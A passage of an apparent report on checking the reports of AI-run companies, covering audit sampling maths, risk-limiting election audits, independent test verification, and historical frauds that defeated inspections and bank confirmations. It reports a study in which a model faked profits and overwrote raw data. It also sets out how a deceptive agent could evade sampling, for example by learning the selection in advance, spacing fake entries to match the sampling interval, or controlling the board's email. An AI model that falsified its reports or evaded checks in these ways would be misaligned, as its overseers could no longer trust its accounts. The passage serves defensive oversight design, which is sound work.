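An inspector who starts from the distributor's stock list can look for a random sample of the 2,000 pallets instead of all of them. If many are missing, even a small sample will probably include a missing one, and the board can calculate the minimum sample size.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a fraction p of the pallets on the list is missing. A pallet picked at random is on its rack with probability 1 − p, so if the inspector makes n independent picks, the chance that she finds every one of them is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

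chance of finding at least one missing pallet = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of the pallets is missing and the inspector checks n of them, a 95% chance of finding at least one missing requires (1 − p)^n to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). If 5% are missing, this comes to 58.4, so she has to check 59. If 1% are missing, she has to check 299. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers. The audit manual of the GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, lists 58 items for the 5% case, and checking that many gives a 94.9% chance.

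The formula assumes that the inspector could pick the same pallet twice. In practice she won't, and every pallet she finds makes the missing ones a larger share of the rest. If D of N pallets are missing, the chance that she picks none of them in n checks is a product of n fractions:

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − D − 2)/(N − 2) × …

This finite-population correction reduces the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing pallet:

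| Missing pallets out of 2,000 | Checks by the simple formula | Checks with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 59 | 58 |
| 20 | 299 | 277 |
| 1 | 5,990 | 1,900 |

The correction hardly matters until the sample is a sizeable part of the stock. A company with two million pallets would also need only 59 checks to detect a 5% shortage. The number of checks depends mainly on the size of the shortage the board wants to detect. The inspector would have to check 95% of the warehouse to have a 95% chance of noticing that one particular pallet is missing.

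A sample of 59 pallets would reveal a shortage of 5% or more at least 95% of the time, but it would miss a 1% shortage more than half the time. Finding all 59 pallets therefore doesn't mean that the list has a 95% probability of being correct.

The inspector must also recognize a fault when she sees one. If she notices only four out of five faults, a fault rate of 5% works like a rate of 4%, and she needs 74 checks. If she never opens the boxes, she will pass pallets of empty ones however many she checks.

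Boards that expect a few harmless errors need larger samples. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, GAO's table requires 45 items if the auditor will accept no faults, 78 if she will accept one and 105 if she will accept two. She has to choose how many faults to accept in advance. If she finds a fault among 45 items, she can't add another 33 and use the row for one fault, because this would give a bad warehouse a second chance to pass.

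### Sampling dollars instead of pallets

A random sample of pallets is as likely to include a $2,000 pallet of dishcloths as a $20,000 pallet of coffee machines. Monetary unit sampling instead draws individual dollars from the book value, which makes the coffee machines ten times as likely to be selected.

The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it in 1963. Audit samples often contain no errors, and the usual statistical formulas then put the uncertainty at zero. Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University wanted a method that gave a sensible upper limit on error even when the sample contained none.

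Suppose the board can tolerate an overstatement of $1 million, or 5%, in the distributor's $20 million of stock. This amount is the tolerable misstatement.

1. The inspector divides 3 by 5% to get 60 selections, then divides $20 million by 60 to get an interval of about $333,000.
2. She adds up the book values down the list, so that each pallet covers a range of dollars. A $12,000 pallet that follows the first $115,000 of stock covers dollars 115,001 to 127,000.
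3. She draws a random starting point within the first interval, say dollar 120,000, and selects that dollar and one dollar per interval after it. The first selection falls in the $12,000 pallet.
4. She finds each selected pallet and compares its true value with its book value.
5. She projects any error onto the whole interval. If the $12,000 pallet is worth only $9,000, the error is 25%, and the projected overstatement is 25% of $333,000, or about $83,000.

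A line of the stock list worth more than the interval is always selected. GAO counts an error in such a line at its actual amount, because the line represents only itself.

If all 60 selections are correct, the inspector can be 95% confident that the overstatement is less than three intervals, or $1 million. If one of the 60 is a pallet that doesn't exist, her best estimate of the overstatement rises from zero to $333,000 and the upper limit rises to about $1.6 million, which is more than the board can tolerate.

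Sixty is therefore the minimum, and it applies to stock that the board expects to be almost free of errors. Inventories often have more errors than that. In 26 inventory audits that the National Academies describe, the median share of items with an error was 15.4%, although researchers chose these audits because they contained many errors. GAO uses monetary unit sampling when it expects errors in at most 10% of sampled units, and other methods when it expects them in more than 30%.

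Monetary unit sampling is also poor at finding understatements. A $20,000 pallet booked at $100 has a 0.03% chance of selection, and a pallet that isn't on the list has none. As the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, notes, no sample drawn from recorded items can detect unrecorded ones. The test for omissions therefore needs a separate sample, from a source such as the haulage company's shipping log. These logs often contain no dollar amounts, in which case GAO suggests a sample at least 25% larger, which would be 75 items here.

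### A reporter that expects the check

These calculations assume that the selection has nothing to do with where the faults are. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an agent that falsifies the list can choose where to put the false entries.

It could put the whole $1 million into one line. An inspector who picks 59 of 2,000 lines at random has only a 3% chance of picking that one. With monetary unit sampling, she is certain to pick it because the line is larger than the sampling interval. Whichever method she uses, she should check every line whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable amount, as AS 2315 also suggests.

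The agent could instead add 5% to the value of every pallet. Each error would be about $500 and might pass for a pricing difference. But all 60 selected pallets would contain an error, and projecting those errors across all the pallets would give the full $1 million. The inspector would miss the overstatement only by dismissing the small errors. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), auditors may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further checks.

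A more cautious agent would keep the total small. If it invents 20 pallets worth $200,000 in total, 60 selections have about a 45% chance of finding one. The board chose the sample size to detect a $1 million misstatement, so missing a smaller one isn't a failure of the method. Next month's draw offers another chance to find it.

The agents also decide the order of the list, which matters when the inspector selects at a fixed interval. Suppose an agent guesses the interval and enters 60 nonexistent pallets worth $16,667 each, spaced exactly $333,333 apart. The inspector's selections have the same spacing, so they hit either all the false pallets or none. The chance of a hit is $16,667 ÷ $333,333, or 5%, instead of 95%. The board can prevent this by shuffling the list before the draw or by drawing all 60 dollars independently.

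The most effective way to cheat a sample check is to learn the selection in advance. If the warehouse agent learns on Monday which 60 pallets the inspector will ask for on Tuesday, it can have drivers assemble those pallets overnight from other stock. The inspector will then find no errors in the sample, no matter how many other pallets are misreported. A larger sample would help only if the agent ran out of goods or time.

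So the order of events can matter more than the size of the sample:

- The agents hand over the complete list first, and the board keeps a copy or a hash of it. Otherwise they could delete a false line once it came up.
- The board then makes the draw itself, using a random number that nobody could have known when the agents wrote the list. If the agents knew the number, they could run the draw themselves and put the false pallets where it wouldn't land.
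- The inspector goes to the racks at once, before anyone can rearrange them.
- A pallet she can't check counts as missing, unless other good evidence accounts for it. Both the FRC and GAO have this rule. Without it, an agent could claim that every false pallet had left that morning.

### A machine's count against paper

Election officials in Colorado have used risk-limiting audits since 2017. These audits compare a voting machine's count with a random sample of the paper ballots. *ClipAudit* (2017), a paper on audit methods, calls the paper ballots the "ground truth" of an election. If the reported winner did not win, the chance that the audit misses the error is at most a limit set in advance, called the risk limit. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit at 5% for statewide contests, and the state chose 3% in 2025.

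As the machines scan each ballot, they print a number on it and record how they read the ballot. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes hashes of the counties' records so that outsiders can detect later changes. State officials choose the sample with a 20-digit number that comes from rolling 20 ten-sided dice in a public meeting (Boulder County, 2026). Then one Democrat and one Republican read the chosen ballots, and software compares their reading with the machine's. According to The Colorado Sun, discrepancies that could affect the margin lead to another round of checks, and the state can order a full recount.

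The same formula gives a rough sample size. Suppose one candidate leads by 1% of the ballots. Each time the machine credits the leader with a vote that belongs to the other candidate, the gap is wrong by two votes, so errors on 0.5% of ballots could account for the whole lead. Finding at least one of these errors with 95% probability requires checking 598 ballots.

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) puts the figure for a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit at about 1,200 ballots, presumably because a real audit has to allow for some harmless discrepancies. By contrast, it reports that an audit comparing the totals of whole batches in Connecticut would require people to read more than 500,000 ballots. The distributor's board should insist on a list of individual pallets, because if the agents report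 only a total for each warehouse, the inspector has to count entire warehouses.

Auditors also need to know how many ballots each batch contains, and they shouldn't take this number from the machine they are checking. Fuller and colleagues note that errors about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit.

Duplicate numbers can also hide a false record. If two ballots carry the same number, both match one machine record, which leaves room for another record that belongs to no ballot. An auditor who starts from the paper ballots will never find the false record. Similarly, an agent could put the same label on two pallets and use the spare line of the stock list for a pallet that doesn't exist. The total would still be 2,000, and every pallet on the racks would have a matching line. To catch this, the inspector has to start from the list or look for duplicate labels.

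Companies could also copy the rule for what happens after an audit finds an error. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) distinguishes between audits that have a good chance of finding an error and risk-limiting audits, which must have a large chance of leading to a full hand count whenever the outcome is wrong. Finding a missing pallet doesn't protect a company if its board accepts the agent's explanation and changes nothing. The board should decide before drawing the sample which results will trigger a full count.

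The Colorado Secretary of State reports that the audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. This is good news about the machines, but it can't show how well the audits would catch a wrong result, since there may not have been one.

Elections are also easier to check than companies. Voters mark the ballots themselves, so the evidence doesn't come from the machine being checked, although officials still have to guard the ballots. Many of the distributor's figures, such as the value of its stock, have no comparable independent record.

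### Redoing the work

Reperformance means the checker repeats a calculation, control or task and compares the result with the reported one. It can catch errors that a visit to the racks would miss, such as a formula that values every pallet $300 too high. It can also catch deliberate misstatement if an agent tampered with the calculation, for example by adding $2 million to the total. But the checker needs her own formula, because the agents' spreadsheet would repeat their mistake.

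But redoing a calculation with false inputs only reproduces the false result. A board that recalculated the profit from the company's files could have exposed 8 of the 31 fake profits that Lu and colleagues observed, but probably not the 23 where the model had also overwritten the raw data. A board with its own copy of the original files could have exposed all 31.

GAO tells auditors to assess the data before they rely on a recalculation. In its example, an auditor multiplies an average loan balance of $1 billion by an average interest rate of 8% and expects interest of $80 million, but the company has recorded $95 million. Managers explain that the rate averaged 9% and that the company borrowed more during the year, which accounts for $14.5 million of the $15 million difference. The auditor accepts this only after examining letters and loan statements from the lenders. Without those documents,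 her recalculation would have relied on numbers the managers gave her to justify the $95 million.

The two methods work well together. Software can repeat the distributor's entire stock valuation with little effort, while the inspector checks a random sample of the inputs against the stock on the racks and with the suppliers.

### When agents write the software and the tests

AI-run organizations depend heavily on software that agents write, and the same agent often writes the software's tests. Rerunning those tests is a weak form of reperformance because they may share the program's errors. If an agent misunderstands "value the stock at cost", it may use selling prices in both the program and the tests, so the tests pass even though the valuation is wrong.

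Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared an agent's own tests with tests by an independent verifier. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. The verifier used the same model but hadn't seen the agent's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone. After reading the program, it could add tests but not change the first set. The agent saw examples of failures but never the tests, for much the same reason that a warehouse agent shouldn't see the list of selected pallets.

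The researchers then tried both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. Over five runs, the agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The two sets tied on 34 of the 46 faults, and the verifier's did better on 11 of the other 12. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, did no better than the agent's own tests, but the study included only one such model, so this is weak evidence about outside models in general.

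The agent had understood the specification and written correct programs, but it left parts of them untested. For example, one program handled repeated payment requests correctly, but the agent never tested whether this still worked when the user logged in again. If someone later broke that feature, the agent's tests would still pass.

Independent tests also raised many false alarms. If a single failed test had stopped a release, the verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of the invalid tests failed because of a mistake in Sion and April's own software, which ran them without the inputs they needed. Correcting this mistake reduced the number of blocked cases to 8, and using only valid tests reduced it to 2. Sion and April couldn't measure how often the tests would stop a faulty program, because the agent never produced one.

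### Does testing everything replace sampling?

AI systems can compare all 10,000 of the distributor's monthly orders with the invoices and delivery notes. Checking every order removes the risk that a sample misses the faults by chance, and it can find a single wrong invoice that 59 random checks would almost certainly miss.

AS 2315 warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a large misstatement, because the test may be wrong for the purpose or the auditor may not recognize the error. Matching documents against each other also can't expose ones that the agents made up to agree. Someone still has to ask customers whether the goods arrived, and since this takes time and money for each order, the board will usually have to ask only a sample of customers.

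False alarms multiply as well. If the AI wrongly flags 1% of sound orders, people have to investigate about 100 of them every month.

A full test is still a good way to choose which orders to look at first, but GAO cautions that results from hand-picked items apply only to those items. If all the suspicious orders are genuine, the board has learned little about the rest and needs a random sample of those too.

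Sampling can also show how far to trust the AI checker. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), human experts judge a sample of the answers that an AI checker has approved. The method releases later answers without review only if the sample shows that errors are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the answers approved under one fixed rule are wrong, the experts must judge 59 in a row and find no errors. In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as the experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

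The guarantee holds only if the AI that writes the answers and the AI that checks them both stay the same after the experts finish. A model update would break this assumption, and so would an agent that behaves well only while the experts are reading. The board would have to keep sampling answers after release, without letting the agents know which ones the experts will see.

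## How have inspections and outside confirmations been defeated?

A board can draw its own sample, send its own inspector and write to the bank, and still get a false answer, as six company frauds exposed between 1938 and 2020 show. In all but the oldest, someone made a visit or obtained an outside confirmation, the kinds of check that auditors trust most, and was reassured. People committed all six frauds, but AI agents could also use most of the same methods.

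### Stock, tanks and building sites

McKesson & Robbins was a large American drug company. When the scandal broke in December 1938, about a quarter of its $86.6 million in assets existed only on its books, according to Time (1939). The false assets belonged to the crude drug department, which an impostor calling himself F. Donald Coster ran with the company's assistant treasurer. Time reported in 1938 that the department claimed a profit on its foreign operations every year and recorded it as additional inventory and money owed by customers.

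Auditors at the time rarely attended stock counts and relied on written statements from the company. McKesson's auditors later testified that, for the foreign sales, they had also seen a contract with a sales agency, a guarantee from the agency's parent company, supposedly in Liverpool, and a credit report that described the parent as sound. The documents supported one another, but none of them required anyone to look at the drugs. The company's treasurer helped expose the fraud. American auditors then made it normal practice to attend stock counts and write to customers about their debts.

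Attending a count doesn't help if the company has prepared the thing being measured. Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, in New Jersey, reported tanks full of soybean oil. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the tanks and issued receipts for the oil, and Allied's owner, Tino De Angelis, borrowed against the receipts. In June 1960 an anonymous caller told the subsidiary's chief executive that the tanks held mostly water. According to Fortune (2024), the caller said that a metal chamber filled with oil sat under the measuring hatch, so an inspector who lowered a weight through the hatch would always find oil.

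In a surprise inspection that followed, the inspectors found water in five tanks and saw that someone had welded every other opening shut. Yet the business carried on for three more years. According to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*, De Angelis also stole blank receipts and forged his own, so a lender could not have used even an accurate measurement of the tanks to tell whether a particular receipt was real. The fraud came out only in November 1963, when losses on soybean futures bankrupted Allied and the receivers looked for its assets. Today I Found Out's *The Great Salad Oil Swindle*, a popular history, adds that warehousing firms of this kind usually hired the client's own employees to watch the stock between inspections.

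The distributor's pallets could mislead an inspector in the same way if the outer cartons held air fryers and the inner ones were empty. She would have to take a pallet apart to find out.

ZZZZ Best, a Californian carpet-cleaning company founded by Barry Minkow, reported that restoring buildings after fires and floods brought in 89% of its $33.3 million revenue over nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Internal Probe Turns Up ‘Questions’ on Financial Statements*. Minkow later admitted that 90% of the restoration jobs never existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minkow Is Convicted on All Charges*.

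Two auditors made outside checks. The first, George Greenspan, confirmed the restoration contracts with Interstate Appraisal Services, which Clikeman says was a shell company controlled by Minkow's accomplices. The second, the large accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, insisted on seeing a restoration site. Minkow picked a new building in Sacramento, put up ZZZZ Best signs and brought the auditors in on a Saturday morning. In a television interview transcribed on Amara, he said he had given a guard there $50 to recognize him.

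The building and the construction work were real, but other people had done the work. A phone call to the owner or the insurer could have revealed this. According to *ZZZZ Best*, a set of university course slides, the auditors signed a confidentiality agreement and made no such calls.

Ernst & Whinney resigned in June 1987 because it suspected that a major contract did not exist. The law allowed it to wait six weeks before revealing why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Case Places SEC Procedures Under Scrutiny*. The Hustle's *The secretary who helped uncover one of America’s strangest Ponzi schemes* describes how Minkow had also been overcharging customers' credit cards by a few hundred dollars at a time. One of those customers pursued the matter, and her story reached the press. SuperMoney, a consumer finance site, says that story caused the fall in the share price that led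 lenders to call in their loans.

### Letters from the bank

Parmalat, an Italian dairy and food group, claimed to have €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2002, in a Bank of America account in New York held by Bonlat, its Cayman Islands subsidiary. The SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that neither the account nor the assets existed, and that Bonlat's auditors certified its financial statements relying on a forged confirmation.

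American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* traces a forged Bank of America letter used in the fraud. The auditor, Grant Thornton, reportedly prepared a request to the bank, but it is unclear whether it mailed the request itself or let the Parmalat subsidiary do so. Bank of America says it never received the request. Three months later, a reply appeared on the bank's stationery, listing three accounts with a total of about $4.7 billion. It carried the signature of an employee at the right office, who says she never signed it. Italian prosecutors confirmed that the forgers had used a scanner, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*.

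In December 2003, under pressure from the Italian market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank again, and this time the request reached it. The bank replied that the document was a fake, and Parmalat told the public that the account did not exist, the Taipei Times (2003) reported. The forged letter had served as evidence of about $5 billion for nine months before a three-line fax exposed it.

Peregrine Financial, a futures broker in Iowa, had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. In July 2012 it reported holding about $380 million for customers, with just over half of it at US Bank. That account actually held about $5 million. Peregrine's founder, Russell Wasendorf, had deceived his regulators by renting a post office box and passing it off as the bank's address. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission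 v. US Bank, NA*, he put the box number on a forged bank statement, and the regulators sent their confirmation requests there. Wasendorf collected them and replied with documents he had altered using Photoshop and an inkjet printer.

Peregrine's auditor posted the confirmation request herself, but the firm's staff had prepared it and handed her the envelope. The CFTC (2013), the American futures regulator, reported this finding when it barred her from practising before the agency. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, made a similar mistake by taking the address from a letter that supposedly came from the bank. Its president, Roth (2012), told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* that the address, a post office box, had not looked odd because banks often use such boxes for confirmation requests.

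The bank may nevertheless have sent one truthful reply. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against US Bank, alleges that a bank employee filled in the NFA's form in May 2011 with the real balance of $7.1 million, returned it to the NFA and gave Wasendorf a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent the NFA his own version. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*, a trading firm's blog post, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a similar episode, in which the false figure arrived by fax a few days after the true one. The Journal relied on an unnamed person, and Roth's testimony mentions only inflated confirmations for 2011. If the account is right, the NFA had the true balance a year before the collapse and could have resolved the contradiction by calling the bank.

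In January 2008 Wasendorf also instructed the bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account, and he repeatedly asked it to tell him about any questions it received. A bank customer can apparently do this quite easily. The distributor's board should therefore write its own right to ask the bank about the account into their agreement, and make sure that no agent can cancel that right.

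In the summer of 2012 the NFA ended the fraud by switching to an electronic confirmation system, which bypassed the post office box but needed the firm's authorization. Wasendorf gave it on 8 July, and the next day the authorities had his written confession. The NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the telephone. The manager confirmed the $5 million and said the figures the NFA had received for 2010 and 2011 were also inflated. By then Wasendorf had embezzled $215.5 million over about 20 years.

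### Outsiders who lie

Some of the letters supporting the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, came from a real firm at its real address. Between March 2016 and April 2018, a director of Citadelle, a small accounting company in Singapore, issued 13 letters stating that it held Wirecard money in escrow, or on behalf of others. The letters covered more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). In January 2026 a court sentenced the director to ten years in prison for falsifying accounts, and a British businessman to six and a half years for instigating five of the letters. Both men have said they will appeal.

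Wirecard later claimed to have €1.9 billion in escrow at two banks in the Philippines. The Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam* reports that a lawyer's firm was supposedly holding the money. Real employees also seem to have helped issue documents from the banks. The head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering council told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that both banks had dismissed junior officers who took part. The Inquirer's *DOJ indicts bank officer in $2.1 billion Wirecard fiasco* reports that prosecutors indicted one bank officer and dismissed complaints against several other people for lack of evidence.

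In June 2020 the banks told Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young, that they could not match the account numbers to any accounts, and the auditor refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Fortune (2020) reported that one bank said Wirecard was "not even a depositor". The Philippine central bank's governor said none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

For years, the evidence had come from people who only claimed to hold the money, or from individuals inside a bank who had no authority to speak for it. ZZZZ Best used a similar source, an appraisal firm managed by Thomas Padgett. He was a friend Minkow had met in a gym, and he was later sentenced to eight years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Appraiser Sentenced to 8 Years*. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme, had less need for cooperative outsiders because his own firm had custody of his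 clients' assets.

### What the fraudster controlled

McKesson's managers had only to satisfy people who read documents. The others had to defeat an inspection or a confirmation, and each did so by controlling one part of it:

| What the fraudster controlled | Example | How a checker can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The place and time of the visit | ZZZZ Best's building in Sacramento | Choose the site herself, arrive unannounced, and ask the owner who did the work |
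| The object | Allied's oil chamber | Test parts that the company did not prepare, such as the bottom of the tank |
| The channel | Parmalat's letter | Send the request and receive the reply herself |
| The contact details | Peregrine's post office box | Find the address from a source outside the company |
| The person who answers | Wirecard's escrow letters | Ask the institution that holds the asset, through its head office |

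A checker needs to take every precaution that applies, because a fraudster can exploit a single gap. Peregrine's auditor controlled the posting but not the address. An auditor who had posted a letter to Citadelle would have controlled both and still been lied to. An accomplice is the hardest of these problems to guard against, but also puts the fraudster at risk because someone else knows about the fraud. The best defence is to ask a second outsider with no connection to the first. For Wirecard, this was the bank behind the trustee. For the distributor, it could be the haulage company as well as the supplier.

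### What AS 2310 requires

The PCAOB replaced its confirmation standard partly because auditors kept violating it. The Federal Register (2023) mentions continued inspection findings and enforcement actions, including for failures to keep control of the confirmation process. The new standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

Auditors must choose the items to confirm, send the requests directly to the outside party and receive the replies directly. If a reply goes to the company first, the auditor must ask the outside party to send it directly, and if no direct reply comes, she must treat the request as unanswered. A purely oral reply also counts as no reply. These rules address Parmalat's letter, however the request was sent.

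Auditors must also check that the request has the right address and goes to someone who knows the answer. The standard lists warning signs that somebody has intercepted a reply, such as a missing signature or a sender's address that differs from the one on the request. Wasendorf's replies might have passed the address check, because the requests already carried his address. Comparing the addresses is useful only if the auditor got the original one from a reliable source.

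For money held by others, a company's own bank statements are not enough. The auditor must obtain a confirmation or look directly at the outside institution's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. After Peregrine, the NFA proposed getting similar view-only access to brokers' accounts, so that it could check any balance on any day without asking the broker or the bank. It also planned to compare the balances automatically with the brokers' daily reports. The distributor's board could check its $5 million the same way, if it logs in from its own computer and doesn't follow a link from the bookkeeping agent. Wasendorf had also forged printouts of online balances.

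Many auditors now send confirmation requests through an electronic service. AS 2310 allows this only if the service has effective controls against interception and the company being audited can't override them. For instance, the auditor would have to find out whether the company owns part of the service.

The wording of a request also affects its reliability. If it states a balance of $5 million and asks the bank to agree, a clerk may sign it without checking. A blank form makes the clerk look up the figure. The PCAOB considers blank forms potentially more reliable but warns that fewer people will answer them. Blank forms also offer little protection against someone like Wasendorf, who knew which figure to write in. Requests that ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong are weaker still, because a fraudster can satisfy one by throwing it away. The PCAOB's standard doesn't accept them as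 sufficient on their own.

Accomplices can still defeat confirmations. Auditors must consider anything they know about an outsider's motives or lack of independence, but they may know nothing, and a letter from an escrow agent like Citadelle could look like evidence from a knowledgeable outside source. Under AS 2310, auditors should also consider the substance of the company's arrangements with third parties when they choose which cash to check. For a company that keeps billions with a small firm abroad, that should mean tracing the cash to a bank.

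### What AI changes

None of the six frauds used AI, so their lessons for AI-run organizations are partly conjecture. They do show that a document's appearance was poor evidence of its origin even without AI. Minkow forged documents by cutting, pasting and using correction fluid, Parmalat's forgers used a scanner, and Wasendorf fooled a regulator with a home printer.

AI could reduce the labour of forging records. Roth listed forged bank statements, confirmations, cashier's cheques, deposit tickets, receipts and printouts of online balances at Peregrine, all for one bank. Keeping such a set consistent for years is hard work for one person. An agent could probably do it for hundreds of suppliers, with invoices, receipts and emails that agree to the cent. The only evidence that agents would do this comes from staged experiments like that of Lu and colleagues. But a board that accepts documents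 from the company should assume that a complete and consistent file takes almost no effort to forge.

Telephone calls can also be faked. ZZZZ Best used people to stage calls, and software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. If the bank seems to be calling the board, a familiar voice therefore proves little, and the board should hang up and call a number it found independently. A video tour of a warehouse proves little too, because an agent could film a different warehouse, replay last month's footage or generate the video.

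Wasendorf had to rent a post office box to intercept his regulators' mail to the bank. The distributor's agents already run its email and keep its list of contacts. When a board member sends a request through the company's email to an address from the company's files, the agents control both the email system and the address, even if none of them is planning a fraud. The board therefore needs its own email account and its own list of contacts for banks, suppliers and landlords.

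Agents have no bodies, but they can hire people, as Luna has done to staff its shop. An agent could plausibly stage an inspection by paying someone to hang signs in a building, greet the inspector or move pallets overnight, though this is conjecture. The person might think it was an ordinary job. Minkow's guard was paid only $50 and just had to recognize a face.

AI makes forgeries more convincing, so it is riskier to accept documents from the company. But AI doesn't change the bank's own records, so better forgeries don't help against a checker who has reached the real bank by a route the agents don't control. Such checks are also getting cheaper, since software can compare every account balance with the company's report each day.

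An AI-run organization may also lose the human informants who helped in the older cases. A treasurer helped to expose McKesson, and a man who said he worked the night shift told American Express about the water in Allied's tanks. If agents do the buying and the bookkeeping, fewer people can notice a fraud, and copies of one model may not report one another. The distributor still has forklift and lorry drivers, who know which racks are empty. An inspector should talk to them in person, and the board should give them a telephone number that is answered by a person, not an agent.

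## Can an organization be built so that its reports can be checked?

The distributor's drivers can contradict the stock list because they move the pallets while an agent writes the list. Many companies divide work like this on purpose, a practice called segregation of duties. They have different parties authorize a transaction, hold the assets, record the transaction, and reconcile the records with the assets. A storekeeper who steals a pallet then needs an accomplice to delete it from the books, and a bookkeeper who records a nonexistent pallet needs one to hide that it's missing from the warehouse.

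### One pallet through the distributor

So far, agents have had nearly all of these duties at the distributor. Suppose the board divides them up:

| Duty | Who has it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing | The buying agent proposes an order and a manager approves it | Receive goods or change the books |
| Holding | An outside warehouse company keeps the pallets and a bank keeps the money | Place orders or change the books |
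| Recording | The bookkeeping agent | Approve orders, or release goods or money |
| Reconciling | An accountant who works for the board | Any of the above |

The buying agent requests a $10,000 pallet of air fryers. The manager checks that the supplier is on a list the agent can't edit, and approves the order. When the pallet arrives, a worker at the warehouse company counts the cartons. She doesn't see how many the agent ordered, so she can't copy the number. Her employer sends the receipt to both the bookkeeping agent and the accountant. The bookkeeping agent compares the order, the receipt and the supplier's invoice, then enters the pallet in the stock list. The manager releases the payment. At the end of the month, the accountant compares the stock list with the warehouse company's list, and the recorded payments with the bank's.

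If the bookkeeping agent adds a pallet that doesn't exist, its list will be one pallet longer than the warehouse company's. The agent also has to explain in the books where the $10,000 came from. If it enters a payment, the bank will have no record of it, and if it enters a debt, the supplier can deny it. The same comparison would catch an honest mistake, such as the warehouse agent forgetting to record that the 40 pallets had left.

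Accomplices can still defeat this arrangement, as Wirecard's did. It also can't reveal a bad decision that everyone recorded correctly, such as the buying agent paying twice the market price, because all the records will agree.

### Who holds the assets?

Bernard Madoff managed his clients' money, held it in his own brokerage firm, and sent the clients reports about it. *The Madoff Investment Securities Fraud*, Coffee's 2009 testimony to the US Senate, identified two basic failures. One was the lack of an independent custodian. A custodian is a bank or broker that holds assets for their owner. The law already required investment advisers to use a "qualified custodian", but any registered broker qualified, including the adviser's own firm. The other failure was the auditor, a three-person firm that included a secretary and a semi-retired 80-year-old partner.

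A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones. In a mutual fund, an independent custodian makes this difficult because it buys and sells securities on the manager's instructions but won't hand the proceeds to the manager. It pays out only to investors who redeem their shares. Coffee told the Senate that in nearly 70 years under a law requiring custodians, no registered mutual fund had turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. But mutual funds also had independent boards and better auditors, so custodians may not be the only reason. Coffee knew of one large Ponzi scheme that had a custodian. That custodian was complicit, but it later paid about $569 million in restitution, so the victims had someone to recover money from.

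Independently held records can expose fraud only if someone checks them. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which centrally holds securities for American brokers, had records that could have exposed Madoff. In 2006 he gave the SEC his DTC account number and expected a telephone call to end the fraud by Monday, according to the ABA Journal. The SEC never checked his trading with the DTC or any other independent source. It had received at least six substantive complaints over 16 years and carried out three examinations and two investigations, according to the inspector general's summary in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

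After the fraud, the SEC (2010) amended its custody rule so that custodians must send account statements directly to most clients at least every quarter. Previously, an adviser could send its own statements if an accountant conducted a surprise examination each year. Most advisers who hold client assets, or can withdraw them, now need the surprise examination as well. If the accountant finds a material discrepancy, she must notify the SEC within one business day. If she resigns or the adviser dismisses her, she must report it within four business days and explain any problems with the examination that contributed to her departure. By contrast, Ernst & Whinney could wait six weeks to explain why it had left ZZZZ Best. According to Crowe's *What Investment Advisers Should Ask About the Custody Rule* (2026), advisers with custody must still generally use a qualified custodian and undergo a surprise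 examination or another form of verification.

The SEC still let advisers hold client assets themselves or through a related firm, as Madoff had. It encouraged independent custodians but worried that requiring them would end many accounts popular with small investors, who often get advice and brokerage from a single firm. An adviser that uses this arrangement needs an extra report on its controls. The accountant who writes the report must verify that the firm's records are reconciled with those of an unrelated custodian, such as the DTC. Without this step, the surprise examination would depend partly on documents from the firm under examination.

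Independent custody doesn't prevent theft by someone who can give the custodian orders. The SEC had recently accused several advisers of stealing from accounts at independent custodians. If the distributor's bookkeeping agent can tell the bank to pay anyone, the $5 million isn't safe there. The bank's record would show the payment only after the money had gone. The board should limit whom the bank may pay as well as who may see the balance. It should also make sure the warehouse company doesn't hire the distributor's own staff to watch the stock, a common practice in Allied's day.

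### The same rules in software

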